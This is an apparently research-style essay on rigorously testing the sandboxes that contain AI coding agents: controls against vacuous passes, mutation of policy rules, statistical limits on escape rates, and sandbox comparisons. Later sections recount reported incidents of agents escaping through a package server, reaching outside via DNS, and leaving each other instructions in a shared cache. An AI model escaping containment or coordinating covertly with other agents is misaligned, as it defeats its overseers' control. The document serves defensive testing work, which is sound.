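Controls can rule out more than one explanation for the same pass. Ge, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Doc2Harness*, test software that language models wrote for running coding agents. In one test, a scripted stand-in for the model asks the software's file-reading tool to follow a symbolic link to a file outside the workspace. The test passes if the file's contents do not appear in the next request to the model. But they would also be missing if the tool could not read any file. Ge and colleagues call this a vacuous pass, and they use three kinds of control to exclude it:

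1. The tool reads an ordinary file, and its contents must appear in the request. This shows that a leak would be visible.
2. A shell command follows the same link, which the rule under test does not forbid, and must be able to read the file. This shows that the link works and the file is readable.
3. The tool follows a link to a file inside the workspace and must succeed. This shows that the software does not refuse all links.

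When testing a jail, the second control is a run without the jail, and the third is an allowed operation inside it. Ge and colleagues attached at least one control to 130 of their 328 tests. Some tests share a control, and one control covers six tests. If a control fails, they record every test that depends on it as failed.

The verdict for an escape test then depends on both runs. In the table below, "expected refusal" means the specific error or termination that this jail produces. The refusal counts only if the child also completed its allowed operation.

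| Control without the jail | Jailed run: canary got out | Jailed run: expected refusal | Jailed run: other error, crash, timeout or no start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canary got out | Fail: breach | Pass | Fail: outcome unknown |
| Child ran, but no canary | Fail: breach, and the control needs repair | Fail: jail not tested | Fail: jail not tested |
| Child did not start or finish | Fail: breach, and the control needs repair | Fail: jail not tested | Fail: jail not tested |

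Only one of the nine combinations is a pass. A leaked canary is always a breach, even if the control failed, because the child could not have guessed the string. A canary can leak despite a failed control if, for example, the listener was briefly offline during the control run.

Whoever repairs the fault needs the reason after "fail", because a breach means the jail needs changing, while "jail not tested" usually means the test does. SandboxEval's broad definition of "denied" would give a real refusal and a failed probe the same label.

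### Rotten green tests

A rotten green test passes ("green") but contains an assertion, the statement that compares a result with the expected one, that it never executes. *Rotten Green Tests* (Delplanque, Ducasse and colleagues, 2019) describes DrTest, a tool that finds these tests by combining source code analysis with a record of what executes during the test. Among 19,905 tests in mature projects written in Pharo, a programming language and environment, it found 294 rotten ones, or about 1.5%. Some had gone unnoticed for at least five years.

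*RTj* (2019), which describes a similar tool for Java, reports 427 rotten tests. In 253 of them, the assertion ran only if a condition was true, and in one example the condition was never true. Another 48 ended before reaching the assertion. One of the remaining tests applied its assertion to each item in a list that was always empty.

Aranega, Delplanque and colleagues (2021), in *Rotten green tests in Java, Pharo and Python*, found bugs that rotten tests had hidden in Pharo and Python programs. *Rotten Green Tests in Google Test* (2023) traces the problem to harnesses that count a test as passed if it reports no failure. It builds the detection into a widely used C++ test framework, so developers don't have to change their tests or run a separate tool.

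The same faults can let an escape test pass without running its assertions. The test may loop over a list of forbidden files that turns out to be empty, or return early because a sandbox program is missing. A tool that detects unexecuted assertions would flag both.

The detector would not flag a harness that asserts "the canary is not in the output" after the child has failed to start. The assertion runs and is true, but the detector does not check whether the child's actions ran.

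### Vacuity in model checking

Researchers in model checking had met this second problem earlier. A model checker is a program that examines every possible behaviour of a model of a system and reports whether a given property always holds. A standard example is the property that the system eventually acknowledges every request:

always (request → eventually acknowledged)

If a model never produces a request, the property that every request is acknowledged holds only because there is nothing to acknowledge. Computer scientists call such a result vacuous.

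Purandare and Somenzi, in *Vacuum Cleaning CTL Formulae*, describe vacuity detection as a search for properties that hold and would still hold if they were stricter. In the example, the checker replaces "eventually acknowledged" with "false":

always (request → false)

This stricter property can hold only if no request ever occurs. If the model satisfies it too, the original result was vacuous.

Beer and colleagues developed an early method for finding such results. According to Hill, they reported that in hardware verification at IBM, typically 20% of properties were trivially true in the first verification runs, and that this always pointed to a real problem in the design, the specification or the environment. Kupferman and Vardi extended the method to a richer language for writing properties. They note in *Vacuity detection in temporal model checking* that most tools provided no evidence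 to explain a positive answer, and that Beer and colleagues had also shown how to generate an informative example of a property being satisfied.

An escape test claims that whenever the child tries to read the canary, the jail refuses. This claim is also true if the child never tries, so the test can pass without testing the jail. The harness can check its own records for an attempt, and if there was none, the test must not pass. A record of one attempt and the refusal that followed shows that the jail was tested.

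*Bounded Loops* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) examined checks that decide whether an AI agent has finished a task. In code that had already shipped and passed review, it found 47 vacuous checks that let bad work through, for example by accepting an agent's work after the agent had deleted it. One check was supposed to catch invented legal citations, but it built its search pattern from a list of known law report series, so it never examined an invented case that cited an unknown series.

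Test writers can easily make the mistake of taking their list of forbidden paths from the jail's own policy. If someone deletes a path from the policy, the test for that path disappears too, and the suite still passes. The list has to come from a separate statement of what the jail is supposed to protect.

### Removing one rule at a time

Mutation testing checks whether the tests would fail if the protection were gone. The tester deliberately introduces one small fault, called a mutant, and runs the suite. If no test fails, the suite cannot detect that fault. *A Survey of Access Control Misconfiguration Detection Techniques* (2023) credits Martin and colleagues with first applying mutation testing to access-control policies, the rules for who may do what.

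Hill took the program that checks evidence bundles and disabled, one at a time, the 112 statements that could refuse a bundle. Only 37 of the removals made a test fail, so anyone could have deleted any one of the other 75 statements without causing a test failure.

Hill then fixed four known bugs and added a test for each, which changed the result to 39 of 119. The fixes added seven refusals but did not improve testing of the old ones. Writing a test for each unnoticed refusal raised the result to 112 of 119. These figures come from one program, which Hill also wrote, but they suggest that a suite based only on past incidents can leave many rules untested.

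For a jail, the procedure could run as follows:

1. The harness runs the whole suite with the normal policy. Every test must pass, with valid controls, or the procedure stops.
2. It copies the policy, removes one rule from the copy and starts the jail with it.
3. It confirms that the child can start and complete an allowed operation.
4. It runs every attempt and counts the removal as noticed only if a canary gets out or a forbidden change takes place.
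5. It goes back to the full policy and repeats these steps with the next rule.

The first step prevents a mistake that Hill made. One series of removals scored 119 out of 119, but two tests had already been failing before Hill removed anything, so every removal appeared to cause a failure. The fourth step prevents a similar error. If removing a rule stops the jail from starting, every test fails with "jail not tested", and someone counting carelessly would treat that as a success.

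Many jails deny everything the policy does not allow, so they have few prohibitions to remove, and the tester adds a permission instead. For an egress test, the harness adds the testers' listener to the list of allowed domains, and the canary must then reach it. *Mutation Analysis for Security* (2013) includes a mutation of this kind, which adds a rule to test the default that applies when no other rule does.

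A perfect score shows only that the tests detect the removal of existing rules. Hill's tests eventually detected all 143 removals that counted, but the program still accepted a bundle in which one file was a link to a file outside the bundle. The program had no rule against such links, so there was no rule to remove.

Tests can also become too closely fitted to known mutants. After Bhardwaj and colleagues repaired their checks, the checks caught all 209 deliberately damaged results. When they damaged results in new ways without changing the checks, the checks wrongly accepted 23.3% of them. Jail testers can guard against this by having someone who did not write the tests choose some of the policy changes.

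### A suite of 40 passing attempts

Suppose a company has a suite of 40 escape attempts, and its harness reports 40 passes. The testers then add start messages, skip counts and positive controls, and run the suite again.

| What the testers find | Attempts | What it shows about the jail |
|---|---|---|
| The child never started | 6 | Nothing |
| The harness skipped the test | 4 | Nothing |
| The canary was unreadable even without the jail | 5 | Nothing, since the attempt would have failed anyway |
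| The control succeeded and the jail refused the attempt | 25 | The jail stopped this attempt |

Only 25 of the 40 results count (40 − 6 − 4 − 5), or 62.5% of the suite. The testers have not found a breach. Once repaired, the other 15 attempts might all be blocked, but any of them could also succeed. The testers should report "25 blocked, 15 not tested", and the build should fail until someone repairs the 15.

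The jail's policy has ten rules. The testers remove each in turn, and seven of the removals cause a test to fail. A future update could remove any of the other three rules without causing a failure. Those rules may work well now, since the removals test the suite and not the strength of the rules.

Each unnoticed rule needs its own explanation. Suppose the only attempts against the first rule are among the six whose child processes never started. Repairing the launcher fixes that. The second rule forbids a folder that another rule also hides, so removing either rule alone changes nothing. The testers can remove both together and check that the canary gets out. The third has no attempt against it, so someone has to write one. The survey of access-control testing describes Margrave, a tool that takes two versions of a policy and generates requests that one would allow and the other would refuse.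 A similar tool for jails could suggest the missing attempt.

The two figures measure different things. If all 40 attempts worked but tried to read the same forbidden folder in different ways, the suite might detect the removal of only one rule in ten, whereas a suite of ten working attempts, each aimed at a different rule, could detect the removal of any of them. Neither figure is the share of attacks that the jail would stop. The score of seven out of ten also gives every rule the same weight, although one may protect the company's signing keys and another a folder of temporary files.

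### False alarms

A harness that fails on every doubtful result will sometimes fail even when the jail works. Suppose each run of a child has a 0.5% chance of going wrong because the machine is busy. With 40 jailed runs, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.995^40, or about 18%. Adding 40 control runs raises it to about 33%. Developers who see false alarms in about a third of builds will probably start to ignore the suite or switch it off.

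One retry reduces the chance to about 0.2% if the faults are independent. The harness should retry only when the result is "outcome unknown" or "jail not tested", and should record how often this happens. It should never retry after a breach, because a leaked canary proves that the jail is broken, even if it leaks in only one run out of 20.

Some warnings are accurate but unimportant. Beer and colleagues found a real problem behind every trivially true property, but *Vacuity in practice*, by Ben-David, Copty and colleagues, cites later reports that engineers did not regard every vacuous result as a problem. This may be partly because later definitions of vacuity were broader. Similarly, when a rule in an escape suite duplicates another, the testers can record the reason and accept it, but a child process that never started always needs repair.

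Strictness can also depend on where the suite runs. Jeon made missing results fail the build in the automatic release system but not on developers' computers, which normally lack some databases. The same compromise is reasonable for an escape suite, as long as nobody treats a pass on a laptop as permission to release.

The full procedure also takes 16 minutes at two seconds per run. The 40 attempts and their controls need 80 runs, and repeating the attempts with each of ten rules removed adds 400. A team could run the attempts and controls on every change, and do the rule-removal runs only once a night or when the policy changes.

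### Running hostile code without the jail

The positive control is dangerous because it runs a hostile program without containment. The safest approach is to make the program's success harmless by having it read a file that the harness created or send a random string to a listener that the testers own. An AI agent is a poor choice for this run because nobody can be sure it will stop after the one planned action.

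The control can also run inside a second barrier. Marchand and colleagues put each weakened container in a virtual machine for this reason, and a tester can remove the jail inside one too. But the outer barrier must not block the attempt itself. An egress control will always fail if the virtual machine has no network, so the listener has to be inside the virtual machine or on a private network that leads nowhere else.

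*EVOMAL* (2026), a study of coding agents that pick up malicious code and store it for later use, shows one way to measure harmful programs. The researchers removed almost all of the host's environment variables, put fake credentials in a temporary home folder and ran a local listener that logged every request. No traffic from the malicious code reached an outside network.

The tester can often remove only the rule that should block the attempt, as in the closer control suggested for Dyff. This is also less dangerous than removing the whole jail. If the canary still doesn't get out, another rule may be blocking the same attempt, and the tester has to find that rule before the control can work.

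Attempts to fill a disk or exhaust memory need a disposable machine with a small disk and little memory, because a successful control run uses up both. A setting meant for the control run could also end up on users' machines, which is even harder to notice. The harness should therefore keep its weakened policies in separate temporary files, delete them afterwards and finish with one more jailed run under the policy that users will receive.

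## How much a run with no escapes shows

Suppose the company with 40 escape attempts repairs the 15 that tested nothing, and the jail then blocks all 40 while every control succeeds. The testers now know that these 40 attempts fail against one version of the jail, with one policy, on one kernel, but they don't know whether a different attempt would succeed.

Running the same 40 tests again adds little, because a scripted child that makes the same request under the same conditions nearly always gets the same result. A thousand refusals of that request are barely stronger evidence than one. Repetition helps mainly when chance affects the result, as in race conditions. Andronchik and Lokhmakov left replays of past attacks out of their comparison of sandboxes for a related reason. A replay tests one piece of attack code, not the type of flaw behind it, and many sandboxes would pass simply because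 of how they are built.

### An upper limit for agents

An AI agent may try something different each time, so repeated attempts are more informative. Let p be the chance that one attempt escapes. If the attempts are independent, the chance that none of n attempts escapes is (1 − p)^n. Testers can then work out how large p would have to be for a clean run to have only a 5% chance of happening:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

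For 100 attempts, 0.05^(1/100) is about 0.970, so the 95% upper limit on p is about 3%. For large n, 3/n gives almost the same answer.

| Attempts, all unsuccessful | 95% upper limit on the escape rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

The 3% limit means that a jail with a higher escape rate would have produced 100 failed escape attempts in a row less than 5% of the time. It is not an estimate that agents escape 3% of the time, and it does not give the true rate a 95% probability of being below 3%.

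A jail can pass this test and still be quite weak. If each attempt has a 1% chance of escaping, a run of 100 attempts has a 37% chance of producing no escapes. After such a run, the next 100 attempts would still have a 63% chance of including at least one.

Showing that escapes are very rare takes many attempts. Testers would need about 70,000 attempts without an escape to show that the escape rate was no higher than one in 23,500, the share of runs with break-ins in Anthropic's first review.

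The limit needed depends on what an escape could damage. Anthropic divides the risk into the likelihood of a failure and the harm it could do, and argues that the possible harm grows as agents gain abilities and access. A 3% limit might be acceptable for a disposable machine with nothing on it, but not for an agent that holds the keys to a company's servers.

Only real attempts count towards n. If the agent declined to try in 40 of 100 runs, n is 60 and the limit rises to 4.9%. Attempts by one model may also be far from independent, because it tends to produce the same plans across runs. In the extreme case, 100 runs that repeat the same ten plans provide no more evidence than ten runs, and the limit is 26%.

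### Stronger models, larger budgets and changed jails

The limit applies to one combination of model, prompt, budget and jail. A stronger model has its own escape rate, which the formula can't predict from the weaker model's failures to escape. Help Net Security's *Breaking out* (2026) reported in March that every successful escape in SandboxEscapeBench had relied on a known weakness. By July, OpenAI's agents had found previously unknown flaws in the package server.

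A larger budget also raises the chance of an escape. Suppose none of 100 one-hour attempts succeeds. If the true escape rate is at the upper limit, an attacker who makes ten such attempts has a 26% chance of escaping at least once. One ten-hour attempt could be more dangerous than ten one-hour attempts, because the agent can build on what it learned in the first hour.

A trial of OpenAI's GPT 5.6-Cyber shows that the result of an escape test depends on both the sandbox and the time the agent is given. *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the tester's conclusion that an ordinary virtual machine was not enough to contain the model. A comment under the post quotes the tester's result for Firecracker, which has a deliberately small attack surface. The agent froze the machine but did not escape, and the tester added, "It may have, given even more time." The result is encouraging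 for Firecracker, but it applies only to the time the agent had.

Changing the jail also makes the old result obsolete, since an update can open a hole. Even an unchanged jail can become less secure if someone publishes a flaw in its engine, because attackers who could never have found the flaw themselves can now use it. A clean run from before the flaw was published doesn't show that the jail can stop them.

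### Ways to cover more attacks

Testers can widen a suite in several ways, and each leaves a different gap.

| Method | What it adds | What it can still miss |
|---|---|---|
| More scripted attempts | Known kinds of attack | Anything the writers didn't think of |
| The same attempts under other policies and systems | Faults that appear only with certain settings | Attacks missing from the script |
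| Automatically generated tests | Combinations nobody would write by hand | Breaches the oracle can't recognise |
| Agents told to escape | Plans that respond to what the agent finds | Routes beyond the model's skill or budget |
| Outside attackers | People with other habits and knowledge | Flaws nobody looked for or reported |

Varying the settings often takes fewer runs than it seems. A policy with ten on/off settings has 1,024 combinations, but six well-chosen policies can cover every on/off combination of any two settings. The flaw in sandbox-runtime appeared with just one unusual setting, an empty list of allowed domains.

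Outside attackers can find serious faults in products that their makers already test. According to *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, the Pwn2Own hacking contest in Berlin added a category for coding agents in 2026. Contestants had to cross a security boundary during ordinary use, and they demonstrated vulnerabilities in Claude Code, Codex and Cursor. Some were flaws the vendors already knew about.

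### SandDriller: escape tests written by a program

Generated tests need an oracle that can detect a breach even when the attack isn't known in advance. AlHamdan and Staicu built one in *Sanddriller* (2023) for sandboxes that run untrusted JavaScript in the same process as trusted code. These sandboxes control which objects the untrusted code can reach, rather than relying on the operating system.

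Every ordinary JavaScript object has a link to another object, its prototype, from which it inherits features. That object may have a prototype too, and so on up a chain. If the chain leads out of the sandbox, the untrusted code may be able to follow it and gain the trusted code's powers. AlHamdan and Staicu call an object with such a chain a foreign reference. SandDriller searches for foreign references in these steps:

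1. It takes an existing JavaScript program as a seed. The seeds come from the language's official conformance tests and from the tests of V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine.
2. It creates variants by adding elements that are common in known breakouts.
3. It adds checks on every object that passes between the trusted and untrusted code.
4. If a check finds a foreign reference, SandDriller uses it to try to change something outside the sandbox or perform a privileged operation.
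5. If that works, SandDriller removes unnecessary code until only a short demonstration of the breach remains.

The fourth step, like finding a canary, proves a breach instead of just suggesting one. Many tools that test JavaScript engines with generated programs check only for crashes. They would miss most of these breaches, because the untrusted code can leave the sandbox without crashing anything.

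AlHamdan and Staicu used SandDriller to test six sandboxes on three versions of Node.js, the software that runs JavaScript outside browsers. They used 46,606 seed programs and made more than three billion checks in 17.27 hours. SandDriller recorded 115,085 violations and 48 hard crashes, which affected five of the six sandboxes.

A few causes accounted for most of the violations. The researchers grouped the violations into 13 distinct problems and listed 12 confirmed, previously unknown security issues. Their abstract has a narrower count of eight unique breakout vulnerabilities and two crashes. By publication, developers had fixed eight of the problems and marked one sandbox as deprecated.

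One critical flaw affected vm2, a sandbox with about 3.5 million downloads a week. Its developers had already dealt with many breakouts, but this one used a fairly recent JavaScript feature, which old tests would not necessarily have covered. Conformance tests make useful seeds because their writers try to cover the whole language, including features that few programmers use.

The zero-escape formula can't be applied to the sixth sandbox, where SandDriller found no escapes, because the checks were not independent escape attempts and the seed programs were not a random sample of attacks. If a sixth of the checks fell on that sandbox, the formula would give a meaningless limit of about six in a billion. SandDriller's oracle also covers only two of the four security aims that AlHamdan and Staicu identified. It tests for changes outside the sandbox and for privileged operations, but not for code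 that blocks the trusted program with an endless loop.

### Comparing engines without trying to escape

Testers can also examine how a sandbox is built and maintained. Andronchik and Lokhmakov compared five products on attack surface, information leaks, compatibility with extra protections, published flaws, patching and automated testing of the engine's code. The table shows two of their measures of attack surface and how each product updates its engine.

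| Product and engine | Kinds of system call reaching the host, light workload | Risky kernel features reachable, out of 14 | Engine updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| arrakis, Cloud Hypervisor | 5 | 12 | Last in February 2025, over 15 months before the paper |
| e2b, Firecracker | 13 | 7 | Self-hosted default 399 days old |
| microsandbox, libkrun | 22 | 11 | Every one to three months |
| gVisor | 33 | 5 | Continuous |
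| Daytona, runc | 57 | 11 | Comes with Docker |

The two measures of attack surface give different results. arrakis makes the fewest kinds of system call on the host, but a program inside it can reach the largest number of risky features, partly because it can use the kernel's virtualisation interface. gVisor makes many more kinds of call but refuses several risky ones. A reachable feature is not necessarily exploitable, and Andronchik and Lokhmakov deliberately give no overall ranking.

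A short list of published flaws can be misleading too. libkrun has none, but Andronchik and Lokhmakov leave it unranked on that measure because its developers run no automated search for flaws and the two researchers know of no academic study of it. AlHamdan and Staicu looked at JavaScript sandboxes that use separate processes or other strong barriers. They found no public security advisories for any of them and expected them to resist most attacks, but then discovered serious problems in two of them by hand.

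The patching results are the most relevant to escape tests. When flaws were disclosed in coordination with the developers, a fix for the engine was usually available immediately. Products then took from zero to more than 471 days to adopt a new engine version, and some fixes never arrived. A suite of known attacks could therefore pass on the latest engine and fail on the version a customer runs, so the harness should record the engine and kernel versions with every result.

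### Scoring a sandbox's design

The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy, published in March 2026, offers a more general way to describe a design. TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring* (2026), a column by the chief executive of the software vendor Coder, explains how it works. The taxonomy divides a sandbox into seven layers: isolation from the host, resource limits, files, network, credentials, control of actions, and logging. Each layer receives a strength score:

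| Score | What enforces the limit |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing |
| 1 | A rule that the program can ignore |
| 2 | Software that the program can't bypass from inside but an operator could reconfigure |
| 3 | The kernel, with no way to undo the limit once it applies |
| 4 | The design itself, because the resource doesn't exist inside the sandbox |

The project has scored 26 products, but it inferred almost all the scores from documentation. The scores are useful for choosing which products to test, but like a correct Kubernetes network policy, they can't show that anything enforces the limits. The project also provides a probe that people can run in a real sandbox.

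A layer can fail even if its score is accurate. Under the taxonomy, data theft counts as addressed if the file, network and credential layers all score at least 2. Coder's chief executive estimates that the network boundary in OpenAI's July incident would score 2. That score would meet the requirement for the network layer, but the agents still got through the boundary.

The taxonomy recommends combining products and taking the highest score at each layer. This works only if every path goes through the stronger product. In SaltBench, a sandbox around shell commands did not protect against the agents' file-reading tool, so a combined score could have been high despite this gap.

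The column's author also tried to score the rest of OpenAI's environment but found too little public information. In Harvard Gazette's *When AI goes rogue* (2026), the computer scientist James Mickens says that a company has good reason not to publish a detailed description of its sandbox, but that more people examining it would find more problems.

### Can a sandbox be enough for a capable agent?

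The July incidents started an argument over whether sandboxing had failed or OpenAI had simply built a weak sandbox. The cryptographer Matthew Green assesses the arguments in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (2026). He points out that OpenAI rebuilt the package server without fixing a weeks-old flaw in its Linux kernel, and that an agent used DNS, the system that turns hostnames into addresses, to reach a remote chatbot in September, two months after OpenAI's first repairs.

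His most troubling argument applies even when the sandbox holds. In a passage Willison quotes, Green observes that agents in separate sandboxes left each other instructions in a shared package cache, and that those instructions changed what the recipients did. If personal agents exchanged instructions through email and shared documents instead, they would have the ingredients for a worm, a program that spreads by copying itself.

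An escape test is poorly suited to detecting that danger. The test with two child processes would detect an unwanted channel through a package server. But email is meant to carry messages, so a canary that arrives by email doesn't prove a breach unless the policy forbids that message.

The strongest reply is that these incidents count against badly built sandboxes, not against sandboxing itself. The security researcher Thomas Ptacek, also quoted by Willison, argued that even an open-weights model from 2025 could manage this kind of escape with the right tools, and that people were surprised only because they assumed OpenAI's sandboxes were sounder. Coder's chief executive makes a similar case, though a software vendor may have a commercial interest in saying so. The Firecracker trial supports the reply, because the same tester's agent beat an ordinary virtual machine but not the one designed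 for security. Developers can also use capable agents to find flaws in their own sandboxes and fix them before they are exploited. Mickens wants to go further, with new hardware and software that make escapes harder.

The reply is convincing for evaluations that can run offline. A container with a fixed set of packages and no outgoing connection would have closed the July route. The reply is much weaker for a working assistant, which has to send messages and change files that other people and programs trust.

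OpenAI's *Inside the Codex sandbox* gives an example of this problem in a coding agent. The agent could alter a software package inside the project folder, where it is allowed to write. If the user's editor later ran that package, malicious code would run outside the sandbox. OpenAI therefore relies on model training as well as the sandbox. SC Media's *AI agents need boundaries they can’t override* reports seven case studies of sandbox escapes in popular coding tools, all of which involved trusted software outside the sandbox.

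A harness can test this route if it includes the trusted software, in this case an editor. The child leaves a harmless altered package in the project, and the harness opens the editor as a user would. If a marker then appears outside the project, the sandbox has been breached. The control uses the same editor and package without the sandbox.

CoSAI, an industry group that works on AI security, describes a gym-booking agent whose permissions specified which service it could call but not whose booking it could change. No improvement to the sandbox would fix this, because the service itself has to check whose booking the agent is changing.

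A sandbox is still worth using despite these limits. According to Willison, the security researcher Johann Rehberger found an attack on Claude Code's auto mode that he says works 80% of the time. In a few runs, auto mode's filter stopped Claude from shutting down the malicious program. Rehberger recommends a sandbox with limited network access for any coding agent that runs unattended.

### How little research measures escapes

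Better data could settle part of this dispute, but few researchers have collected it. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* covers 39 papers from 2023 to 2026 and classes six of them as escape and adversarial benchmarks. Of the three it describes, only SandboxEscapeBench measures whether agents can escape. The other two are SandboxEval and RedCode, which tests whether agents will write or run risky code.

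Researchers have almost never compared isolation designs on a shared benchmark, and many instead test their own design. One sandbox in the survey intercepted 100% of high-risk commands in its developers' own evaluation. The 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate would be 9.5% if they had made 30 independent attempts, and 0.3% if they had made 1,000.

Attacks written by someone else can produce very different results. The ShellSieve system used a language model to propose ways around 1,709 lists of forbidden commands from GitHub, then ran the proposals in a sandbox. Depending on the type of bypass, 69.0% to 98.6% of the lists were fragile. The survey found no isolation paper that retested its own defence under these conditions.

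A shared comparison of the five engines could cost about $1,500. Showing with 95% confidence that an agent's escape rate is below about 1% takes 300 attempts per engine with no escapes, or 1,500 in total, and many of the shorter SandboxEscapeBench runs cost $1 each. Attempts that use 40 times as many tokens might bring the total to $60,000. The comparison would also need a control in which the same agent fetches the same kind of flag from a deliberately weakened version of each sandbox.
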